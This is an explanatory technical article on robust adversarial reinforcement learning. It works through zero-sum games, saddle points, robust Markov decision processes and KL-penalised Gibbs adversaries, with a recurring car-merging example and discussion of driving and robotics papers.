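# Training a reinforcement-learning policy against a learned adversary: the zero-sum game, its equilibrium and what the equilibrium guarantees

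## Background: policies, zero-sum games and saddle points

Adversarial training in reinforcement learning is a way to make a learned controller more robust by training it alongside a second learner that is rewarded when the controller fails. The second learner might push a walking robot off balance or steer another car into the path of a self-driving one. Researchers usually describe the two learners as players in a zero-sum game and attribute the controller's robustness to the game's equilibrium. This explanation relies on a few definitions and on two theorems that are much older than adversarial training.

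### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state *s* (for a car, the positions and speeds of everything nearby). The agent takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

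r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of ordinary training is to find the policy with the highest expected return in one fixed environment.

A pure policy picks a single action in each state with certainty, and a mixed policy randomises. An agent alone in a fixed environment never needs to randomise. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the quantity to maximise at each state is linear in the action probabilities, so putting all the probability on one action is always among the best choices. An agent that faces an opponent may need to randomise.

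### A second player

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players act at the same time in each state. The next state and the reward depend on both actions, and whatever one player gains the other loses. π is the ego policy, which training should make robust (some papers call it the protagonist, the defender or the victim), and G is the learned adversary. J(π, G) is the ego policy's expected return against G. Training updates π to increase J and G to decrease it.

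The smallest useful example has one decision and no later states. An ego car reaches a merge and chooses Go or Yield, while another car either drives normally or cuts in. The ego car's returns are:

| | Other car drives normally | Other car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 10 | 0 |
| **Yield** | 6 | 4 |

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. The ego car's best response to normal driving is Go, and its best response to a cut-in is Yield. The adversary, which controls the other car, has the same best response to either choice. It cuts in, because that lowers the ego car's payoff from 10 to 0 under Go and from 6 to 4 under Yield.

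Now suppose the other car is part of ordinary traffic and cuts in with probability *q*. Go earns 10(1 − *q*) on average and Yield earns 6 − 2*q*, so Go is better whenever *q* is below one half. If drivers cut in one time in ten, Go averages 9 and Yield 5.8. A policy trained in that traffic will learn Go and earn nothing in about one episode in ten.

In a longer game, nobody can read a best response off a table. But once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) use this fact in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then search for a best response.

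### The saddle point

A pair of policies (π\*, G\*) is a saddle point if, for every ego policy π and every adversary G available in the game,

J(π, G\*) ≤ J(π\*, G\*) ≤ J(π\*, G).

The left inequality means that no ego policy earns a higher return against G\* than π\* does, and the right one means that no adversary lowers π\*'s return more than G\* does. Neither player gains by changing alone, so a saddle point in a zero-sum game is the same thing as a Nash equilibrium.

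The right half of the inequality alone provides the robustness guarantee, which is that π\* earns at least J(π\*, G\*) against any adversary. The left half shows that no ego policy can guarantee a higher return, because every other ego policy earns J(π\*, G\*) or less against G\*.

In the merging example, the saddle point is (Yield, Cut-in). If the other car cuts in, switching from Yield to Go lowers the return from 4 to 0, so the left half of the inequality holds. If the policy yields, the other car's switching from cutting in to driving normally raises the return from 4 to 6, so the right half holds. Randomising only averages these returns, so it cannot violate either half. The value at the saddle point is 4, so Yield earns at least 4 whether the other car cuts in or drives normally. The minimum return for Go is 0. In normal traffic, however, Yield earns only 6, while Go would earn 10.

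Not every game has a saddle point in pure policies. In matching pennies two players each show heads or tails; one of them wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In each of the four outcomes somebody would gain by switching. If the matching player must commit to a pure choice and the opponent may react, the matching player gets −1; if the opponent must commit, the matching player gets +1. The general fact behind this is that

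max over π of min over G of J(π, G) ≤ min over G of max over π of J(π, G),

since it never hurts to choose second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 closes the gap. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure choices, the two sides are equal once the players may use mixed policies, and the common number is the value of the game. In matching pennies both players toss their coins fairly and the value is 0.

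If a saddle point (π\*, G\*) exists, the max–min equals the min–max. The right half of the saddle-point inequality makes the max–min at least J(π\*, G\*), and the left half makes the min–max at most J(π\*, G\*). Since the max–min can never exceed the min–max, both equal J(π\*, G\*). Garrido-Merchán adds that, in zero-sum games specifically, all saddle points have the same value, and pairing an ego policy from one with an adversary from another also gives a saddle point.

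### Shapley's theorem

Von Neumann's theorem covers a single round of play. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended it to games with many rounds, which tasks such as driving and walking require. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, the model requires finitely many states, finitely many actions, and some chance at every step that the game stops. Any such game has a value, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. Discounting fits these conditions because a discount factor of γ has the same effect on expected returns as a probability of 1 − γ that play ends after each step.

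The argument also shows how to compute the value. We start with any guess at the value of each state. Each state then becomes a one-round game, whose entries are the immediate reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. By the minimax theorem, each of these games has a value, and we use those values as the next guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the same values from any starting point.

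Garrido-Merchán works through by hand an example with two states, where every pair of actions moves play to the other state and γ is 0.9. The one-round game in state 0 is matching pennies, which has value 0, and the one in state 1 has value 1 to the first player. So V(0) = 0.9·V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9·V(0), which gives V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26. Under one particular pair of policies, the first player earns 6.71 from state 0, nearly two points above the value, because the opponent plays badly. Training curves can mislead in the same way, because a return earned against one opponent depends on how well that opponent plays. Only the return against a best-responding opponent measures what the policy can guarantee.

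In Farina's (2024) statement of the theorem in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, the maximum and minimum may range over all policies, including ones that remember the whole history of play, without changing the value. An adversary with memory therefore cannot reduce a saddle-point ego policy's expected return below its guaranteed minimum.

The theorem's restriction to finite sets is necessary, because a zero-sum game with infinitely many actions may have no value. Robots and cars have continuous states and controls, so extending the result to them requires further assumptions.

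### From robust control to learned adversaries

Designing a controller against an imaginary opponent comes from control engineering. In H-infinity control, the engineer picks the controller that performs best under the worst disturbance an opponent could choose, where the opponent is penalized for the disturbance's size. Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They treated the difference between a real system's state and the state its model predicts as the effect of an outside disturbance.

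The small-gain theorem in control theory makes that substitution precise. If the controller keeps the amplification from disturbance to error at or below some number *g*, the system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose amplification, from error back to disturbance, is below 1/*g*.

Morimoto and Doya trained an "actor" against a "disturber" on a simulated pendulum. For a linearised version of the pendulum, the learned policies were close to the analytical solutions from H-infinity theory. On the full swing-up task, they trained with a pendulum mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The robust controller still succeeded at 3 kg and 0.3, where a standard controller failed. Under the original conditions, the standard controller needed fewer swings.

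The equations of such games become intractable as the number of state variables grows, so the early methods were confined to small systems (Lee and Lee, 2026, *Taming the Adversary*). In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained neural networks by trial and error. Their protagonist controls a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker, and their adversary applies forces at chosen points on that body, such as the hopper's foot. The protagonist receives the reward *r* and the adversary receives −*r*.

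Training alternates between the protagonist and the adversary. The algorithm freezes the adversary and updates the protagonist for some number of iterations on freshly simulated episodes, then freezes the protagonist and updates the adversary in the same way, and repeats. Pinto and colleagues wanted the adversary to keep learning because a protagonist facing a fixed one could overfit to its particular pushes. They also had to choose the maximum force the adversary may apply. At zero force the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much force the protagonist can never do its task.

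They hypothesised that a policy robust to all disturbances would also be robust to differences between the simulator and the world, so nobody would have to list those differences in advance. For example, they observed that higher friction on a new surface amounts to extra force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. Their tests with altered mass and friction supported the hypothesis. But the method has no counterpart to the small-gain theorem, so it does not establish which changes a given set of forces covers.

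On the merging example, the alternating loop reaches an equilibrium if each phase runs all the way to a best response. The adversary starts by driving normally, so the ego policy learns Go. The adversary then learns to cut in, and the ego policy learns Yield. Cutting in is also the best response to Yield, so neither policy changes after that. On matching pennies, the same procedure cycles forever. Pinto and colleagues' algorithm has no step that distinguishes the two cases. It runs for a set number of rounds and returns the final policies. Lee and Lee report another common problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the protagonist and destabilises training with overly aggressive disturbances.

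The adversary at the merging game's saddle point also cuts in every time, which no real driver does. Many current methods therefore penalise the adversary for deviating from a reference distribution G_ref, which describes the environment's ordinary behaviour. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this for driving.

The adversary in that paper generates trajectories for other vehicles that lower the ego policy's return while staying close to such a reference. Together, the adversary and the ego policy should satisfy the saddle-point inequality.

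The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence. For an adversary that chooses among behaviours *b*, it is

KL(G ‖ G_ref) = Σ G(b) · ln( G(b) / G_ref(b) ),

with the sum running over all *b*. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If ordinary drivers cut in one time in ten, an adversary that cuts in half the time lies 0.51 nats from the reference, and one that always cuts in lies ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from it. If G gives any probability to something that never happens under G_ref, the divergence is infinite, so a KL penalty of any weight rules that behaviour out completely.

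Before attributing a trained policy's robustness to a saddle point, we need to know whether the game, with or without the penalty, has one equilibrium or several; whether training finds one; and what the equilibrium value guarantees when the other car may do something that appears in neither column of the table.

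## What the adversary is allowed to change

A saddle point guarantees a minimum return only against the behaviours that the game allows the adversary to choose. This set of behaviours therefore defines the "worst case". Enlarging the set extends the guarantee to more conditions, but it may lower the minimum return and cannot raise it. Designers have let adversaries push on a robot's body, alter its motor commands, falsify its sensor readings, choose the weather and control other cars.

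### Forces and altered actions

In the game of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary's action is a force *b*, which helps to determine the next state s′:

s′ ~ P(· | s, a, b).

The adversary sees the state *s* and acts at the same time as the ego policy. It applies forces with two components at the hopper's foot, or six components across the torso and feet of a simulated cheetah. It can directly reproduce a shove or a gust at those points. It can reproduce higher friction only to the extent that forces at those points, within the maximum size, have the same combined effect.

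Applying forces requires control of the simulator. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoid this by letting the adversary interfere with the ego policy's action instead. In their noisy version, the robot executes

(1 − α)a + αā,

where ā is the adversary's action and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. In their probabilistic version, the robot executes ā with probability α and *a* otherwise. They liken the noisy version to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight, and the probabilistic one to a sudden push.

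*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) writes the noisy version as a + αā, which is a slightly different game. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and α is 0.2. If the ego policy commands 1 and the adversary commands −1, the motor receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under the first formula, (1 − α)a + αā, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 under the second. The first formula weakens the ego policy's command as well as disturbing it, but it keeps the executed command within the motor's range, while the second can exceed that range.

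Whichever formula we use, the adversary can imitate only changes that the motors could have produced. Vinitsky and colleagues give large changes in joint mass and friction as examples of dynamics it cannot represent.

### False observations and persistent disturbances

An adversary can also change only what the robot observes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary that sees the true state *s* and moves first. It shows the ego policy a false state s̃, drawn from a distribution ν(s̃ | s), in which no coordinate is off by more than ε. The ego policy picks its action based on s̃, but the environment continues from *s*. This adversary imitates noisy or badly calibrated sensors.

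Their example is a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. To choose correctly, the policy has to take account of where small errors in its input could lead later. Making it less sensitive to those errors would not be enough.

Because the ego policy never sees the true state, Shapley's theorem does not apply directly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, accordingly model the interaction as a partially observable zero-sum game. Their own concern is with time. If the only rule is that each disturbance *p* must stay below a size ε, the wind may blow hard from the north-west at one step and hard from the south-east at the next. They add a limit on how fast it can change:

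‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

In most of their experiments ε̄ is ε/5, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to fully reverse the wind. If ε̄ exceeds 2ε, the second condition never binds, and the adversary can again choose freely.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit can make the adversary stronger, because a steady push in one direction is harder to withstand than an alternating one. An optimal adversary cannot gain from the limit, since it could push steadily without it, but the limit can help a learning adversary find the steady push sooner.

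### Physical parameters

Some conditions stay the same for a whole episode, such as the weather or the load on a robot. So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, start from a game in which the adversary picks a parameter θ before the episode begins. θ fixes the dynamics, the starting state and what counts as a failure, and the ego policy receives it as an input. The ego policy solves

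max over π of min over θ in Θ of J(π, θ),

where J is 0 if the policy never fails and −1 if it does.

If the adversary can choose even one θ under which every policy fails completely, all policies have the same worst case and the max–min is no help in choosing between them. Suppose we add a column to the merging example in which the other car rams the ego car whatever the ego car does, for a return of 0 in both rows. Go and Yield then both guarantee 0, as does every mixture of them, so there is no longer a reason to prefer Yield. An example from So and colleagues is a snowstorm combined with a starting speed at which no controller could maintain grip.

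They therefore look for the largest subset of Θ on which a single policy can avoid every failure, and train on that. The subset is not known in advance, so their method learns a classifier to estimate it from both safe episodes and crashes, which are less reliable evidence. Their simulator is deterministic, so one safe episode proves that its θ is solvable, but a crash may only mean that the current policy is bad.

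### Other agents

The adversary may be another agent in the same world. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, assume that this agent already has an ordinary policy π̂ and that an attacker has only partial control of it, as in a hijacking that meets resistance. At each step the agent follows

(1 − ε)π̂ + επ̃,

where π̃ is the attacker's policy. The attacker sees the state and moves at the same time as the ego policy. This is the probabilistic version of Tessler and colleagues transferred from the ego policy's own actions to somebody else's.

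In the merging game, suppose ordinary drivers cut in one time in ten and the adversary takes over with probability ε = 0.2. The other car then cuts in with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. Against it, Go earns 7.2 and Yield earns 5.44, so Go is now the saddle-point policy. Yield becomes the saddle-point policy only when ε exceeds 4/9.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, such an attacker changes a fixed ego policy's expected return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε. The return cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

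In ADV-0, the driving method introduced in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the adversary chooses a whole trajectory Y for another vehicle, given the scene X:

Y ~ G(· | X).

X contains the road layout and the initial traffic. The adversary chooses once, before the episode starts, from candidates produced by a generator trained on ordinary traffic. It can imitate an aggressive cut-in, but not a driver who changes plan in response to the ego car.

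### Robust Markov decision processes

Apart from the adversary that falsifies observations, all of these adversaries work by changing what happens after the ego policy acts. An adversary that acts at every step with policy G gives the ego policy's environment the transition probabilities

P_G(s′ | s, a) = Σ G(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

with the sum running over the adversary's actions *b*. Choosing an adversary thus amounts to choosing transition probabilities from a set 𝒫, and the ego policy's problem becomes

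max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

This is a robust Markov decision process, a model that operations researchers developed for problems whose transition probabilities they could only estimate. The set 𝒫 typically contains all transition probabilities within some distance of the estimate (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

The theory depends on whether 𝒫 is rectangular. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

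𝒫 = 𝒫₁ × 𝒫₂ × … × 𝒫ₙ.

With an s-rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary can choose the transitions out of one state without restricting its choices at any other. With an sa-rectangular set, it chooses independently for every state and action. If the adversary must pick one friction coefficient for the whole episode, the set is not rectangular in either sense, because the value used in one state fixes the value in all the others.

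The equivalence also holds in the other direction. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows how to turn a robust problem with a convex s-rectangular set into a two-player game. The states stay the same, and the adversary's actions are the corner points of 𝒫. By randomising over corners, the adversary can reach every other point of the set.

Rectangularity makes the adversary's problem tractable because, against a fixed ego policy without memory, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which it chooses transition probabilities as its actions. Grand-Clément shows that if 𝒫 is also convex and compact (closed and bounded), a saddle point exists in which the ego policy needs no memory.

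Without rectangularity, computing the worst case of even a single fixed policy can be NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the ego policy receives reward in only one state of a network, so the adversary minimizes the reward by keeping the policy away from that state for as long as possible. The constraints on 𝒫 tie the states together so that the longest possible absence would be a tour that visits every other state exactly once. Finding the worst case would therefore determine whether the network has such a tour, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

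Designers can sometimes restore rectangularity by enlarging the state. The wind in Liang and colleagues' work violates rectangularity because the allowed gust depends on the previous one. If the state includes the previous gust, the adversary's options depend only on the current state, although the ego policy may be unable to observe that gust.

### Committing once or choosing again

An adversary that chooses again at every state is at least as strong as one that must commit to a trajectory in advance, because it can follow any committed plan by ignoring the state.

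An adversary that reacts to the ego car can also be strictly stronger than one that fixes its trajectory beforehand. Suppose the ego car enters the left or the right lane and the other car blocks one of them. The ego car gets a reward of 10 if its lane is free and 0 if it is blocked. If the other car has to fix its trajectory beforehand, it can only guess the lane, so an ego policy that picks a lane by a fair coin toss guarantees 5 on average. If the other car can wait to see which lane the ego car enters, it blocks that lane every time, and no ego policy can guarantee more than 0.

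This gap requires some randomness. If the ego policy always took the left lane, a committed adversary could learn that in training and block the lane in advance. When the simulator and the ego policy are both deterministic, an adversary that commits to a trajectory can do as well as one that reacts, provided that the trajectories it can choose from include the one it would have produced by reacting.

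Commitment can also give information away. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the ego policy repeatedly picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which play returns to the start. The adversary decides which action is the good one. With γ = 0.9, the ego policy's best guaranteed return depends on when the adversary decides:

| When the adversary decides | Best guaranteed return |
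|---|---|
| Once, before the episode | 4.29 |
| At every visit, before the ego policy acts | 2.37 |
| At every visit, after seeing the ego policy's action | 0 |

In the first case the ego policy tries an action at random, sees where it leads and chooses correctly from then on, while in the second its past experience is useless. The value of 4.29 also depends on the adversary having to commit to a single action. If it can instead commit to a fair coin that the environment tosses at each visit, the ego policy again learns nothing and the value falls to 2.37.

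Grand-Clément proves that an adversary choosing again after seeing each state behaves as if its set were the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original one. If the original set held a range of friction coefficients, each constant over an episode, the enlarged set also includes roads that switch between ice and dry tarmac from one state to the next. An ego policy trained against the enlarged set has a guarantee that covers every constant coefficient in that range, but it may give up return to guard against switches that do not happen on real roads.

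A guarantee that a randomised ego policy does well against every trajectory in ADV-0's set does not carry over to a driver who reacts, against whom the policy may do worse.

### When the ego policy must randomise

An ego policy sometimes has to randomise even though the physical task gives it no reason to. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the ego policy's goal is to leave a state, and γ is 0.5. Action 1 succeeds with probability *p* and gives a reward of 1 if it does. Action 2 succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and gives a reward of 2 if it does. The adversary picks *p*. If the ego policy always uses action 1, the adversary sets *p* to 0, and if it always uses action 2, the adversary sets *p* to 1. In both cases the policy never leaves the state, so every deterministic policy without memory guarantees an expected return of 0. Choosing action 1 with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73,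 and action 2 otherwise guarantees 0.85.

The adversary's set in this example is s-rectangular, so the adversary chooses *p* before it knows the action. If it saw the action first, randomising would be pointless because the policy could no longer hide its choice. Randomising can also be unnecessary for some sets that link states together. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies sets in which every transition is a fixed blend of a few shared factors and the adversary chooses each factor separately. It calls these sets r-rectangular, and for them there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

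The two games of Tessler and colleagues differ in the same respect. In the probabilistic version, only one player's action reaches the robot at any step, so the ego policy's best action does not depend on what the adversary would have done, and a deterministic policy is enough. In the noisy version the two actions combine, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to randomise. For example, let both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, let α be 0.5, and let the reward be the square of the executed action. If the ego policy always picks the same number, the adversary can pick its negative and reduce the reward to 0. If the ego policy picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, it earns at least 0.25 on average.

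The adversary may need to randomise too, and an ordinary policy network can be bad at it. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot walking east in a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is deterministic, the robot learns which way to lean at each state and may fall over once the wind is gone. Adding independent noise at each step hardly helps, because a little noise leaves the wind predictable and a lot makes it cancel out. A single network with such noise cannot represent a strong wind that may come from either side but keeps to one direction for the whole episode. They therefore train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. In training, the policy faces only the behaviours that the adversary's network can express, which may be a much smaller set than the disturbances the rules permit.

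### Adversaries with goals of their own

So far every game has been zero-sum. Many driving methods instead reward the adversary for causing collisions, while the ego policy's reward also covers progress and comfort. The two rewards do not sum to zero, so the game is general-sum.

The saddle-point guarantee no longer holds after this change. Suppose the other car in the merging game can also crawl in front of the ego car, which never causes a collision but leaves a yielding car with a return of only 1. An adversary rewarded for collisions gains nothing by crawling. It cuts in, the ego policy learns to yield, and neither gains by changing alone. The ego policy earns 4 at this equilibrium, but 4 is not its minimum return, because the adversary was not trained to minimize that return.

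*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues similarly for exact opposition. An attacker that looks only for collisions gives no useful signal about failures such as leaving the road or making slow progress. The ego policy can then overfit to a few kinds of collision and remain vulnerable to other failures. Such an attacker may also become so aggressive that training breaks down. ADV-0 therefore scores each candidate trajectory by the negative of the ego policy's whole return.

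In practice this opposition is approximate. Simulating every candidate trajectory would take too much computation, so ADV-0 compares each one with the ego car's recent paths in the same scene and estimates the return with geometric rules. Those paths do not react to the candidate, so it can look dangerous when the ego car would easily have avoided it, or harmless when it would have provoked a bad reaction.

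Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, replace the zero-sum objective. Their attacker earns reward when a humanoid robot falls, tilts, rotates or moves vertically, and it maximises the value of that reward minus the value of the robot's reward. It can corrupt observations and actions together, but it receives a fixed penalty for each step on which it does so, which encourages it to attack at vulnerable moments such as the approach to a staircase. They argue that a zero-sum attacker is not guaranteed to keep improving during training, and that the robot then overfits to a weak opponent.

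This objection applies to how zero-sum training turns out, not to the zero-sum equilibrium, where the attacker is by definition a best response. Their experiments also do not test the objection in isolation, because they compare clean training, random variation of the simulator, constant attacks and well-timed attacks, but include no otherwise identical attacker with a zero-sum reward.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, object to the objective itself. A zero-sum adversary gains most from situations that nobody could handle, and those teach the ego policy nothing or make it overly cautious. They also point out that an engineer first fixes the policy and the world then tests it, so the players do not really move together. A Stackelberg game has this order, with a leader that commits and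 a follower that responds. Their adversary is the follower, and it maximises

α · (−J(π, G)) + (1 − α) · V\*(G),

where V\*(G) is the highest return that any policy could earn against G. They estimate it by training a separate policy in the adversary's environment. With α = 1 the adversary is zero-sum. With α = 0.5 it maximises regret, the gap between the best possible return and the actual one. A situation in which every policy earns 0 has no regret, so the adversary has no reason to choose it.

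This leniency can lead training to favour a policy with a weaker guarantee, as it does in the original merging game. Take α = 0.5 and an ego policy that chooses Go 49% of the time. If the other car drives normally, the ego policy earns 7.96 where the best policy would earn 10, a regret of 2.04. If the other car cuts in, it earns 2.04 where the best policy would earn 4, a regret of 1.96. The adversary therefore drives normally, and training favours the mixture over Yield, which would earn only 6 against normal driving. But the mixture guarantees only 2.04, about half of the 4 that Yield guarantees.

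So and colleagues remove impossible situations from the adversary's set and keep the game zero-sum. A saddle point of this smaller game still guarantees the policy that game's value against every remaining θ.

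## What a penalty on the adversary does to the game

Instead of removing behaviours from the adversary's set, as So and colleagues do, a designer can leave them in and use a KL penalty to make the unusual ones expensive. With reference distribution G_ref and temperature τ, the objective becomes

J_τ(π, G) = J(π, G) + τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref).

The ego policy maximises J_τ and the adversary minimises it, so the game is still zero-sum. The penalty coefficient τ is measured in points of return per nat. Moving one nat further from ordinary behaviour helps the adversary only if it lowers the ego policy's return by more than τ. If we double every reward, we have to double τ to keep the same game.

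Because the game is zero-sum, the KL penalty subtracted from the adversary's payoff is added to the ego policy's. When the adversary chooses once per episode, the penalty does not depend on π, so the ego policy cannot increase it. In a longer game where the adversary is penalized at every state, the ego policy can influence the total penalty because it helps determine which states occur.

### The Gibbs adversary

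Fix the ego policy and let R(b) be its expected return when the adversary chooses behaviour *b*. The adversary minimises

Σ G(b) R(b) + τ Σ G(b) ln( G(b) / G_ref(b) ).

Since R(b) = −τ ln exp(−R(b)/τ), we can move the return inside the logarithm:

τ Σ G(b) ln( G(b) / [G_ref(b) exp(−R(b)/τ)] ).

This would be τ times a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets summed to one. They sum instead to

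Z = Σ G_ref(b) exp(−R(b)/τ) = E_ref[exp(−R/τ)].

Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution,

G\*(b) = G_ref(b) exp(−R(b)/τ) / Z,

and turns the adversary's objective into

τ · KL(G ‖ G\*) − τ ln Z.

The adversary controls only the KL term, which is zero if G = G\* and positive otherwise. So G\* is its unique best response. This is the Gibbs adversary: the reference distribution, reweighted towards behaviours that leave the ego policy with a low return. The objective at G\* is

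−τ ln E_ref[exp(−R/τ)],

which is called the soft-min of the returns.

### The merging game with a penalty

Suppose ordinary drivers cut in one time in ten. The Gibbs adversary multiplies the odds of a cut-in by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the return the ego car loses when the other car cuts in. Δ is 2 for Yield and 10 for Go. At τ = 2, the adversary multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by e against Yield and by e⁵, or about 148, against Go.

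| τ | Ego policy | Cut-ins | Expected return | Penalty | Soft-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yield | 23% | 5.54 | 0.15 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Go | 94% | 0.57 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| 5 | Yield | 14% | 5.72 | 0.04 | 5.76 |
| 5 | Go | 45% | 5.49 | 2.04 | 7.53 |

The soft-min is the sum of the two columns before it, up to rounding. Yield has the higher soft-min at τ = 2 and Go has the higher one at τ = 5, with the switch near τ = 2.7. The choice of temperature alone can therefore determine whether the car yields.

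The soft-min includes the adversary's penalty, so it is not a return. At τ = 2, Go has a soft-min of 4.49, of which 0.57 is its return against its Gibbs adversary and 3.92 is the penalty.

Comparing the two rows is the right test if the ego policy must pick one action and the adversary can adapt to it. If the ego policy may randomise, neither row at τ = 2 is a saddle point. Against 23% cut-ins the ego car would do better with Go, and against 94% it would do better with Yield. At the saddle point the other car cuts in exactly half the time, which makes Go and Yield equally good, and the ego car chooses Go with probability

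(τ ln 9 − 2) / 8,

or about 30%. The value is 6.02, higher than either pure policy's soft-min. Below τ = 0.91 the saddle-point policy always yields, and above τ = 4.55 it always goes.

So the penalty can make randomising necessary in a game that had a pure saddle point without it. It also weakens the worst-case guarantee. The 30% mixture averages 6.76 in ordinary traffic, compared with 5.8 for Yield, but only 2.80 if the other car always cuts in, compared with 4 for Yield.

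### Between the worst case and the average

Let R_min be the lowest return that any behaviour with positive reference probability can cause, and let *b*_min be that behaviour. Z is at most exp(−R_min/τ) and at least the contribution of *b*_min alone, so

R_min ≤ soft-min ≤ R_min + τ ln( 1 / G_ref(b_min) ).

As τ goes to 0, both ends of this range go to R_min, which is the worst case. The adversary still cannot choose behaviours that have zero probability under the reference.

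The bound depends only logarithmically on how rare a behaviour is, so the penalty is a weak guard against implausible behaviour when τ is small. If ordinary drivers do something once in a million episodes, an adversary that does it in every episode is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference. At τ = 0.1 the penalty reduces the adversary's return by only 1.4 points, so the adversary still gains if the behaviour causes a crash that lowers the ego policy's return by 10.

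As τ goes to infinity, exp(−R/τ) approaches 1 − R/τ and the soft-min approaches the average return under the reference, which is 9 for Go and 5.8 for Yield. The next term in the expansion subtracts the variance of the return divided by 2τ, so at high temperatures the game amounts to maximising the average return with a small penalty on variance.

A moderate temperature also helps with situations that no policy can handle. In the version of the merging game where ramming gives a return of 0, Go and Yield are tied. If ordinary drivers ram the ego car once in a thousand episodes, with cut-ins still at 10%, setting τ = 0.5 breaks the tie in favor of Yield. The soft-min is 3.43 for Yield and 1.15 for Go, because a cut-in also reduces Go's return to 0 and is a hundred times as common as ramming.

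The penalty only partly answers Huang and colleagues' objection that a zero-sum adversary seeks out unsolvable situations. It pushes the adversary toward common behaviour, whereas their regret term pushes it toward solvable situations. In this example, the Gibbs adversary still rams the ego car in 96% of episodes against Yield.

### A penalty is not a limit

A designer could instead forbid the adversary to go further than δ nats from the reference:

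minimise J(π, G) subject to KL(G ‖ G_ref) ≤ δ.

If the limit binds, the solution is again a Gibbs adversary, with its temperature set so that it reaches the limit of δ nats exactly. But this temperature depends on the ego policy. In the merging game, a limit of 0.51 nats lets the other car cut in 50% of the time against any policy. A penalty would need τ = 4.55 against Go and τ = 0.91 against Yield to produce the same rate.

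At a fixed temperature, the adversary's distance from the reference depends on the ego policy. At τ = 2, the Gibbs adversary moves 0.07 nats from the reference against Yield and 1.96 nats against Go. It moves furthest against the most fragile policies, so it may be much less realistic early in training, when the ego policy still fails easily, than it is later.

The two versions also differ in what their values measure. With the limit, the value is the ego policy's worst-case expected return, which is 5 for both Go and Yield at δ = 0.51. The value with the penalty includes a KL term, which we have to subtract to get the ego policy's expected return.

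### ADV-0: a traffic model as the reference

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* starts from a hard limit and ends with a penalty. Its attacker should initially maximise the probability of a critical event, defined as a trajectory that pushes the ego policy's return below a threshold, while staying within δ nats of ordinary traffic. Such events are rare, and a threshold gives the attacker no hint about how to get closer to one. The paper therefore uses the negative of the ego policy's return as the attacker's reward and replaces the limit with a penalty. The attacker's best response is then the Gibbs adversary

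G\*(Y | X) = G_ref(Y | X) exp(−J(π, Y)/τ) / Z(X),

where X is the scene and Y the other vehicle's trajectory.

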